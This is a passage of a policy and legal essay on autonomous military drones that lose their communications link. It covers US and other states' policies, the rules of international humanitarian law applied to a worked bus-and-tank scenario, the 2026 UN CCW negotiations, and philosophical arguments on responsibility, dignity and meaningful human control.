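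The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't fully exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and until 1 October 2027 to begin the command's operations. The command needs legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if none passes. The mission statement is about building cheap unmanned forces quickly and at scale. The parts that Vincent quotes don't mention human judgement or lost communications.

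The 2023 edition of the directive covers every part of the department, so its general rules would apply to the new command. But it assigns the detailed duties of design, testing and operator training to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, and doesn't list a new command with powers like a service's. If the command is going to develop its own weapons, the next edition should name it. Otherwise, it may be unclear who has to test what those weapons do when the link fails.

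### What other states have published

No other government considered here has published a text as detailed as the American one, and the best-known statements from the others contain no specific rule for weapons that lose contact.

The United Kingdom comes closest to addressing loss of contact. In a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, its Ministry of Defence required human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It accepted either real-time supervision or limits set in advance. The second option appears to allow a weapon to attack while out of contact, and the paper doesn't set a minimum for those limits.

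NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include "governability", which means that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The American directive contains a nearly identical principle. Both have the same gap, because a vehicle that has lost its link must disengage or deactivate itself, and this works only if its computer can detect its own mistake.

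China and Russia have set out their views mainly in papers for the Geneva talks. China's 2022 paper lists the impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, among the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. The paper doesn't make clear whether this includes a drone that normally obeys an abort command but can't receive one while jammed. Russia has argued that either an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or deactivate it. If that control system can be a computer on the vehicle, a weapon could meet this requirement without any link to a person.

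Israel has told the same talks that people exercise judgement at many stages of a weapon's life. It makes the Harpy, which selects its own targets, but it doesn't appear to have published a national directive.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gave an assurance about human decisions with the Brave1 trial, but it describes the tested systems and isn't a general rule on what a drone may do after jamming. Ukraine also reportedly bans fully autonomous attacks on people, but without an official text, it is impossible to check how the ban applies to a target that an operator locked on to before the link failed.

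A state that has published no rules for weapons that lose contact may still have some, since armies keep many of their procedures secret. The American memorandum of June also provides for a classified annex.

### Rules and practice

The American record shows that outsiders can learn little from a rule alone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Before the 2023 edition came out, Horowitz confirmed that nothing had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. In January 2023, however, the department told campaigners that it couldn't comment on specific weapons, and in October DefenseScoop (2023) found it still quiet about reviews.

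Nobody had used the review in more than six years. Three explanations are equally consistent with the directive: the United States was building no such weapons, every candidate fitted an exemption, or officials granted waivers.

Practice can also be stricter than the rules. Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and that such misunderstandings have slowed the development of these weapons. An engineer who believed this might program a drone to return home after losing contact, even though the policy would have allowed a request for approval to let it attack.

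A written rule gives investigators a standard to check conduct against. If an American drone lost its link and destroyed a lorry that no operator had selected, they could ask who had approved that mode or signed the waiver. If nobody had, either someone had broken the policy or the drone had malfunctioned. Where a government has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether such an attack broke that government's rules. To find out how American drones actually behave, Congress would need the approvals, the waivers and the results of tests with the link cut.

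## The law of armed conflict and the UN talks

Suppose a commander launches a drone at noon to attack armoured vehicles in a marked ten-by-ten-kilometre area, and sets it to stop at two o'clock. No operator has picked out a particular vehicle. Jamming cuts the link at half past twelve. At one o'clock the drone's software detects a tank on a roadside next to a bus full of passengers, and the drone attacks. The tank is a lawful target, but the explosion kills people on the bus.

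Most of the applicable rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions in wars between states. They bind people and states, not machines, and lawyers can read them in two ways once the communications link is lost. On a narrow reading, a duty binds only people who can still act, so nobody breaks the law by failing to stop a drone they can't reach. On a broad reading, the commander may have broken the law earlier, by choosing a weapon that nobody could recall. Governments haven't agreed on which reading is right. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, a collection of 43 scenarios from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists legal questions for each scenario but deliberately doesn't answer them.

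### When the attack begins

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind much of this law, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that views differ. If the attack began only when the software picked the tank, no human could judge whether it was lawful. On the ICRC's view, the commander has to judge at noon every attack the drone might make anywhere in those 100 square kilometres during the full two hours.

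This analysis covers only weapons that select their own targets. If an operator had locked the drone on to this tank before the jamming began, the Protocol would still apply, but the ICRC's paper would not. The operator would have seen the tank and the road around it, and the main danger would be hitting a bus that arrived in the last seconds. Operators lock most of the guided drones in Ukraine on to their targets in this way.

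### Distinction

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to distinguish between civilian and military objects. When the targets are tanks, the commander can meet most of this requirement before launch. Lawyers class a tank as a military objective by nature, so it will almost certainly still be one when the vehicle attacks.

Other objects become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose. A bus taking soldiers to the front is a lawful target, but not once it has dropped them off and gone back to carrying civilians. A commander who adds buses to a target list can't know which of them will be lawful targets an hour later.

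In the running case the drone aimed at the tank, so the bus raises a question of proportionality. If the software had mistaken the bus for a troop carrier, the question would be whether the attack was indiscriminate. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The law sets no number for "reasonably". The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 20 of 980 civilian vehicles, and a commander who knew that could hardly call a wrong attack unexpected. Whether anyone can meet the duty to avoid indiscriminate attacks in advance therefore depends as much on the amount of civilian traffic as on the software.

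### Proportionality

Under the proportionality rule in Article 51, an attack's lawfulness depends on the civilian harm and the concrete and direct military advantage the commander could expect at the time, not on the actual outcome.

Suppose one drone strike in twenty hits a tank with a bus beside it and kills thirty passengers, while the other nineteen kill no civilians. The average is 1.5 civilian deaths per attack, which a commander might accept for a tank. But the same commander would probably call off the strike near the bus if a live picture showed it. The ICRC rules out averaging, since it wants the user to ensure that every possible strike would be lawful. Applied strictly, this would stop the launch unless the commander could keep the drone away from buses. It would also forbid a great deal of artillery fire if it covered all weapons, so many armies will probably resist it.

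The risk also grows with the number of attacks. If the drone could strike ten times, the chance that at least one strike would hit a tank beside a bus would be 40%. Several states, including Britain and Germany, measure military advantage across an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for linked strikes, such as those by a group of drones sent to destroy the radars of one air-defence system, but not for unconnected ones. By that standard, tanks destroyed elsewhere in the area couldn't justify the deaths on the bus.

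A commander can fulfil this duty before launch where traffic is known and sparse, but it is doubtful that they could do so for an open road at midday.

### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. The commander could do much of this before noon, for example by sending a scout drone, finding out when the buses run and drawing the boundary to avoid their route. But Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

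The article doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. On the narrow reading, it must become apparent to a person who can still stop the attack. At one o'clock there is no such person, so the duty never arises. Military practice supports this reading, since armies have long fired shells that nobody can stop in flight.

In support of the broad reading, the ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require a commander to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, when using one is feasible. It also considers that instructions given in advance aren't enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack.

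A shell is a weak precedent for this drone because it lands within a minute or two on a spot that someone chose, whereas the drone searched for half an hour without contact and chose the spot itself. The broad reading becomes more convincing the longer a weapon searches alone and the easier it would have been to use something else. If the commander had a fibre-optic drone with enough cable, sending this one would be hard to defend. If the only alternative was a crewed aircraft facing heavy air defences, the launch may have been lawful, because what is feasible depends partly on military considerations.

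Choosing a drone's fallback behaviour is also a choice of method. Software that can recognise a tank can probably recognise a bus, so designers could make the drone hold its fire when a bus is within 50 metres of the target. A commander who switched that setting off would struggle to show that they took every feasible precaution. The ICRC doesn't think a technical feature like this fulfils the duty on its own, but the absence of one could be good evidence of a breach.

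States have made rules before for weapons that their users no longer control. A 1907 Hague convention forbids unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The same rule for drones would have disarmed this drone at half past one, half an hour too late to protect the bus.

### Surrender to a machine

Suppose instead that there is no bus, and the tank's crew see the drone coming and hang a white cloth from the hatch. Article 41 protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, which includes people who surrender and people too badly wounded to defend themselves. On the narrow reading, nobody was watching the crew, so nobody should have recognised the surrender. The broad reading gives more weight to "should be", so an attacker can't escape the rule by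 refusing to look. Sending a weapon that can't recognise a surrender has much the same effect as refusing to look.

Better software would only partly solve this. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look like one about to raise it. Wounded people may lie still, crawl or wave incoherently. A lawful target can also become a protected person within seconds.

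A working link lets a drone's pilot accept a surrender. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to the camera of a Ukrainian drone, and its pilot led him to Ukrainian lines. A drone without a link can still hold its fire, but it can guide a surrendering soldier only if its designers planned for that.

If the drone targets people, the commander can't fulfil this duty before launch, because nobody can know then who will later surrender. Limiting the drone to tanks only reduces the problem, since a tank's crew can also surrender. The Protocol separately forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC thinks that swarms of drones that attack people and can't recognise a surrender could breach that rule.

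### Weapons review

Article 36 requires a state to check, before it adopts a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This duty falls on the state, not the commander, and the state can meet it long before launch. Reviewers must consider the weapon's normal or expected use. For a drone built to work under jamming, that includes losing its link, so a review based only on flights with a working radio would miss the most important conditions.

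On the narrow reading, reviewers can approve the drone if at least one normal use would be lawful, such as attacking tanks in an empty desert, and leave commanders to judge other uses. On the broad reading, reviewers should also attach conditions, such as a ban on using it near roads with civilian traffic. The ICRC adds that a state must review a weapon again when software changes affect how it selects or attacks targets. This would apply when units retrain a drone's recognition software in the field, and could mean a new review every few weeks.

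### States outside the Protocol

Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not, but customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, holds them to many of the same rules. The ICRC's study of custom includes distinction, proportionality, precautions and the protection of people who surrender. The duty to review new weapons is less firmly established as custom, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States outside the Protocol can also dispute the details of customary rules. At the UN talks in September 2026, Turkey said for the record that accepting the experts' text did not mean accepting its rules as settled custom, according to the UN transcript.

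### When an empty vehicle fires back

In war, firing at enemy soldiers from an unmanned vehicle doesn't require a right of self-defence, because they are lawful targets whether or not they attack it. Each defensive shot must still meet the same tests as the drone's attack on the tank, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence".

The hard cases involve people who may be civilians. If an armed ground robot loses its link and stops near a village, a man might open its hatch and start taking out the ammunition. If he wants to sell it, he is a thief but still a protected civilian. If he is taking it to the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities and loses his protection while he does so. The ICRC uses a similar example of weapons stolen from a base. Both cases would look the same on camera, so the robot's computer would have no lawful basis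 for shooting the man without knowing more.

The statute of the International Criminal Court allows a defence for people who protect themselves, others or, in war crimes cases, property essential to a military mission. The defence applies only against an unlawful use of force. An enemy soldier who shoots at a combat vehicle is normally acting within the law, so the defence would rarely cover firing back to protect the vehicle.

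A commander can also justify less civilian harm when firing to protect an empty vehicle than when firing to protect one with soldiers inside, because the soldiers' survival counts as part of what the commander gains. If the vehicle is empty, the commander can weigh only the machine and its mission against the harm to, say, a fishing crew who came too close.

Outside a war, killing someone to save a machine is even harder to justify. After Iran shot down an unarmed American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off strikes that he had been told would kill 150 people, because that was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Self-defence in the ordinary sense applies to an empty vehicle only when it can protect people nearby, such as the crews of other vehicles in a convoy; otherwise the vehicle is protecting property.

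States haven't settled the point. Turkey told the experts it understood their text to allow autonomous functions that a person had authorised beforehand, including self-protection. The chair agreed to record the statement, but it doesn't bind other states. The American Directive 3000.09 goes further and exempts from senior review some weapons that defend unmanned vehicles.

### Who answers for a wrong attack

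In the bus case, the answer depends on what investigators find.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that buses used the road and set no limits | The commander, possibly for a war crime, and the state |
| The operator entered the wrong area before launch | The operator, usually through military discipline, and the state |
| The developer hid tests in which the software confused buses with troop carriers | The developer, under national law, and the state |
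| Officials approved the drone without testing it under jamming | The state |
| Everyone took feasible precautions and nobody could have foreseen the bus | Possibly nobody |

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove what the commander was thinking, but there has to be a violation. If the deaths were a lawful accident, the families may have no claim, though some armies make voluntary payments.

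Convicting a person is much harder. For a disproportionate attack, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court have to prove that the accused launched it intentionally and knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who had the bus timetable and ignored it might be convicted, but carelessness, such as never asking about buses, will often not be enough. Prosecutors also can't easily rely on the rule that commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, because a drone can't commit a crime. They would have to charge the commander over the decision to launch.

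An operator who lost the link before the attack could not have stopped it, and has a good defence unless they made a mistake earlier. Developers are further removed from the attack, and an army that accepted their product after its own tests has taken over much of the responsibility. American courts also give military contractors considerable protection from civil claims.

The UN experts' draft said that responsibility can't pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. This rules out blaming the drone but doesn't settle which person in the chain should be held responsible. France told a UN meeting in September that the practical side of accountability still needed work. The last row of the table shows a gap in the law, which is distinct from the moral responsibility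 gap that philosophers discuss.

### The ICRC's proposed limits

The ICRC thinks that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons heavily, but that states disagree too much about how it restricts them. It has called for new binding rules since 2021. Its proposals would have different effects in the bus case.

| Proposed rule | Effect in the bus case |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users can't understand, predict and explain | Could ban the drone if its software changes how it works after launch |
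| Ban weapons that target people | None, since the drone attacks vehicles |
| Allow only targets that are military by nature | Keeps buses off the target list, but doesn't help one parked beside a tank |
| Limit duration, area and number of attacks | Gives fewer buses the chance to come near |
| Allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Would have kept the drone away from the road |
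| Ensure as far as feasible that people can supervise and deactivate the weapon, and otherwise require it to destroy or disable itself | Requires a way to disable the drone, though not necessarily as soon as the link fails |

The rule on places without civilians would protect the passengers most, and armies would find it the most restrictive. It might still allow drones to hunt armoured vehicles in abandoned land along a front line, but not on most supply roads.

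The ICRC doesn't put figures on area or duration. A time limit could be based on how quickly the facts change. At 40 km/h, a bus covers 80 kilometres in the two hours that the commander allowed, but only 10 kilometres in fifteen minutes. If scouts had checked the road and its surroundings to that distance just before launch, their report would have been of some use under a fifteen-minute limit, but of very little use after an hour.

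The ICRC argues that its proposed limits would largely formalize current practice, because autonomous weapons in use today mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and under supervision. It also cites the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before any army had used them in the field. The comparison with lasers is getting weaker, because if the account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, one army has already used software to pick targets in a city.

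### The September text

Under its mandate, the expert group in Geneva had worked since 2024 on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so nobody had agreed that the result would be binding. On the last day of the talks, Friday 4 September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' opposition had put agreement in question. The group still adopted a text that night. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, probably because the chair had told delegates on Friday evening to stop the clock.

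The chair presented the text a week later, in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text characterises autonomous weapons, confirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risk and ensure accountability.

The chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. It therefore covers a drone that obeys its operator while the link works but can select its own targets when the link fails, even if the drone's owner calls that mode a backup.

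Some states interpret the requirement for human control loosely. Italy's delegate said people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Turkey understood the text not to require constant direct control in every phase of use. On that basis, a commander who sets a vehicle's limits may have exercised enough control over what it does an hour later.

Some states thought the group had given up too much to reach agreement. In March, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In September, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement.

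In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for two additions to the July draft. One was a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The other would have restored a rule from earlier drafts that limited targets to those that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

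### The November conference

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are 52% of the parties. By the end of the conference, support had grown to nearly 100 countries, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

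Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week. Løvold is critical of the outcome, but the account is specific:

1. A proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 began with the backing of a clear majority. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening there were square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all its operative parts.
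3. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
5. By half past three both had gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

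States agreed to elaborate an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The change of verb probably matters less than the other deletions. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result in 2024 was a binding treaty, but that committee's mandate specified a convention from the start. The Geneva mandate doesn't commit states to a protocol, so any state can accept the work and still refuse a binding result.

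The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, but Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing.

### The case against a treaty and the case for one

Russia had set out its objections in September, in the session where the chair presented the experts' text. Its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. He added that such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them.

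The American delegate was less blunt. She praised the text but asked for more time, probably several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. She said the group had run out of time to discuss how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state must review a modified one. The United States largely prefers to leave controls to individual states, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

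India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted more deliberation, and Turkey opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

Austria answered that without common rules, each country would develop its own interpretation of the law and weaken it for everyone. After ten years of discussion, it also doubted that more would resolve anything. South Africa likewise asked for a clear mandate to negotiate. A group of 50 states led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

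The bus case supports part of each side's argument. The United States is right that states haven't worked out how the existing rules apply, and a treaty that only required "human control" wouldn't settle the dispute over Article 57(2)(b). But years of technical talks won't settle it either if every state can keep the reading that suits its weapons. A rule would have to specify what a weapon must do after it loses its link, such as hold its fire after a fixed time or near civilian vehicles, and states would have to accept the rule as binding. The September text is useful groundwork for such a rule, particularly because its characterisation covers drones that become autonomous only when the link fails.

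Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and more than 100 states joined each treaty. Russia and the United States joined neither. South Korea, India and South Africa argued in September for keeping the talks in one forum, partly because the CCW includes the major military powers. A treaty made elsewhere could settle the bus case much sooner for its members' commanders, but it would not bind Russian or American commanders.

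## Ethical arguments over attacks nobody can call off

Commanders have to decide whether to launch vehicles they may be unable to recall, even though states haven't settled the law. Philosophers have argued about such weapons since the 2000s, mostly with future robots in mind. Their arguments apply more strongly to some cases of link loss than to others, because a drone that finishes an attack its operator chose raises fewer moral problems than one that searches for people to kill.

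### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft whose artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. When a weapon really chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly answer for its choices.
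3. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the second premise by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict what a machine that learns from experience will do. The commander's order didn't determine what the machine did. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. He thinks killing enemies when nobody will be held responsible for it treats them like vermin.

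The best reply is that whoever launches the weapon accepts the risk, just as an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that this comparison may work for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails for a machine that truly chooses, because the officer would then take the blame for decisions outside their control. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to blame.

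Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison to argue against him. Adults who arm children and send them to fight are plainly responsible for the killings that follow, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone unfit for it. A commander who gives the task to an unfit machine is responsible for the same reason.

This reply is convincing for the vehicles in use today. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that Sparrow's argument covers only machines sophisticated enough to set their own ends but unable to feel pain or pleasure. The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia did not set their own ends. If the Ukrainian account is right, people trained the drones' software to recognise propane tanks and sent the drones into a city. Losing the link doesn't remove responsibility either, because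 a commander who launches a drone into heavy jamming knows that contact will probably fail.

For machines that do set their own goals, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a "blank check". A senior officer or politician would agree in advance to answer for whatever the robots did, which would make it fair to blame that person. The arrangement would tell a victim's family who was responsible, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the attack. Knowing who is responsible doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished, either. An American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, and the Pentagon punished nobody for it.

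Simpson and Müller's view still leaves a smaller gap in responsibility. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that, likewise, nobody might be to blame if a weapon killed, say, one civilian for every 100 enemy fighters it attacked, provided it was as reliable as morality requires. Somebody still has to decide before launch how reliable the weapon must be.

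### Dignity

Some critics would object even if an officer signed for every death. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, grounds a ban in human rights and humanitarian principles. In his view, people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force independently. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the use of force by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity", although a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog notes that he was writing about law enforcement. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms reduce people to data points. Their shared argument is something like this:

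1. Killing a person is acceptable only if somebody who understands the value of a life has decided to do it.
2. Software doesn't understand the value of a life.
3. A weapon that selects people by itself kills them without such a decision.
4. Using it is therefore wrong, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

The usual reply is that shells and mines don't deliberate either. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, argues that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory.

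Comparing these vehicles to shells and mines only partly works. A shell doesn't deliberate, but a gunner chooses where it will land. A mine is a closer match because nobody chooses its victim, but that comparison hardly defends the vehicles. More than 100 states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow thinks the mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

The first premise also has a problem, because a human decision has little moral value unless it is a decent one. The Russian pilots who hunt civilians in southern Ukraine choose their victims personally, but that does not protect the victims' dignity.

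The hardest question for defenders of the objection is how many lives they would give up for it. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake, and autonomous drones would kill five. Someone who accepts the objection has to send the soldiers, which is consistent, but many people would find it a strange way to respect human life. Nobody yet has figures showing that any army faces this choice.

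The objection has little force against a drone that loses its link ten seconds after an operator locks it on to an enemy soldier, because a person made the decision. It applies fully to a robot at a crossroads that selects people by itself. A drone that hunts tanks falls in between, because its software selects a vehicle but the crew inside die.

### Would a machine without fear hold its fire?

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues that machines could behave better than soldiers. Frightened soldiers sometimes shoot harmless people because waiting might get them killed. A machine has no need to survive, so it can wait until a threat is confirmed, or leave. Arkin concludes that armies may use machines if they would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do.

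A calculation shows what his argument depends on. A man is running towards an armed vehicle, and *p* is the probability that he is an attacker. Shooting a harmless man loses 100 points, as in the earlier scoring example. Holding fire against an attacker loses *L* points, the value of whatever he would destroy. If every shot and every attack succeeds, shooting scores better than holding fire when *p* is above 100/(100 + *L*).

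| What the attacker would destroy | *L* | Shoot when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle with a soldier inside | 100 | 0.50 |
| An empty vehicle that its owners prize | 50 | 0.67 |
| An empty vehicle that its owners consider expendable | 5 | 0.95 |

Arkin is right that a vehicle with no crew can be much more careful than a crewed one. But the army sets *L*, and may set it high because the vehicle is expensive or carries secret equipment. There is little sign so far that armies will favor caution. The American directive made it easier to field weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, and none of the armies and companies behind the recent tests has published results that give credit for holding fire.

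Fear also makes soldiers retreat, but the owners of a one-way attack drone gain little if it gives up on a doubtful target. Arkin's argument is therefore much stronger for defence than for attack.

Fear isn't the only cause of wrongful shootings. The Australian trainees described earlier seem to have usually shot the person carrying a camera, even though they were using a simulated remote gun and were in no danger. Software that mistook the camera for a rifle would make the same error without fear.

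### Withdrawal as the default

Even if armies don't share Arkin's optimism about machines, they could still have a vehicle withdraw whenever it loses its link. The case for this is simple:

1. After link loss, nobody can correct a mistaken attack.
2. Withdrawal mainly risks a machine, while a mistaken attack risks people.
3. People matter more than machines.
4. A vehicle that loses its link should therefore withdraw, unless its owners can justify in advance letting it attack.

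The second premise needs some qualification. A one-way drone that abandons its attack has to come down somewhere with its warhead, and an enemy gun that it does not destroy may go on killing people.

Simpson and Müller propose a test that owners could use to justify an attack. The risk to civilians on the enemy's side must be lower than it would be from an all-human force, and as low as technology allows. Protecting the army's own soldiers doesn't justify raising that risk.

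Reducing total deaths doesn't always justify a policy. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would halve everyone's risk, leaving about 20 deaths. Another would leave only about 11, but would raise the risk for one million of the people to 1 in 100,000. Those people could fairly object that the policy made others safer by putting them in more danger. Villagers beside a supply road could say the same if autonomous drones made the war less deadly overall but their road more dangerous.

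The test compares a force that uses robots with one that doesn't. For link loss, we can also compare two settings of the same vehicle, withdrawing and carrying on. Which is better depends on what the army does after a withdrawal. Suppose an army sends drones to destroy a gun in a village. The expected number of civilian deaths is one if jammed drones withdraw and four if they carry on. But if they withdraw, there is a 30% chance that the gun keeps firing. If the army then shells the village, killing 12 civilians, the expected total for withdrawal is 1 + 0.3 × 12, or 4.6, which is worse than carrying on. If it sends more drones instead, killing one more civilian, the expected total is 1.3. Withdrawal is therefore a good default if the army will try again carefully, but not if it will resort to artillery.

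### The reply from military need

Commanders object more directly that jamming is cheap, and that if every vehicle withdraws when jammed, one jammer can defeat them all. Soldiers will then have to do the job in person, and some of them will die. They conclude that an army should let its vehicles attack without a link. Sparrow warned in 2007 that attacks on communications could disable a whole robot force. He also expected that once one country had weapons that could fight unsupervised, every other country would have a strong incentive to get them.

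Enemy jamming caused 31% of the sorties by Jajcay's Ukrainian team to fail. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, reports that some people regard the ethical debate as a peacetime luxury. It quotes Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, who says that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He is probably right, but he is predicting what countries will do, and any government that feels threatened could use that prediction as an excuse.

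Ukrainian officials and soldiers have made narrower claims this year. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages, but also that Ukraine has no official framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. Dmytro Zhluktenko said in August that a person makes the decision to attack with the Hornet, which can finish an attack without contact. The ministry also said that a person makes that decision for the drones in the Brave1 trial. These statements support letting a drone finish an attack under jamming. They don't show that Ukraine needs drones that find their own targets, and even Kokhanovsky described his "Terminator" trial as a one-off.

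A reasonable compromise would let a jammed vehicle finish an attack on a target that an operator had recently chosen, and otherwise make it withdraw. If operators had already chosen targets in half of the sorties that Jajcay's team lost to jamming, this rule could save up to about 15% of all the team's sorties and would abandon about the same share. Supporters of withdrawal should admit that some soldiers might die because of the abandoned sorties. Armies can reduce these losses without letting software choose targets, by using fibre-optic cables, relay aircraft, or an autopilot that flies through the jamming until the link comes back.

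### Control without contact

A commander who adopts this compromise gives up contact with the vehicle during the last part of an attack, but may still keep control of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that people can control a system from a distance in space and time if the system meets two conditions.

They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different, such as whether it would detect children at the target and change its behaviour. They give the example of software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did well on the pictures it was given, but it had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky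 in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The condition fails if this understanding is split between people, as when the programmers might know the software's limits but think the commander is responsible for its targets, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software.

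Once a jammer had cut its link, the drone circling over a road in the earlier example would attack a truck no matter who was climbing out of it. The operator may fully understand this and accept the blame, which satisfies the tracing condition. But if the operator wants to spare children, the drone fails the tracking condition, because their presence would not change what it did. To meet that condition, it would need software that could recognise the children and hold fire.

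In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of the day would fail these tests if they began attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. They left open that future weapons could pass if armies restricted them to suitable operations, and recognition software has improved greatly since then. The two also noted that people can improve tracking by simplifying the environment, such as by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. Confining a drone to empty land along a front line works the same way.

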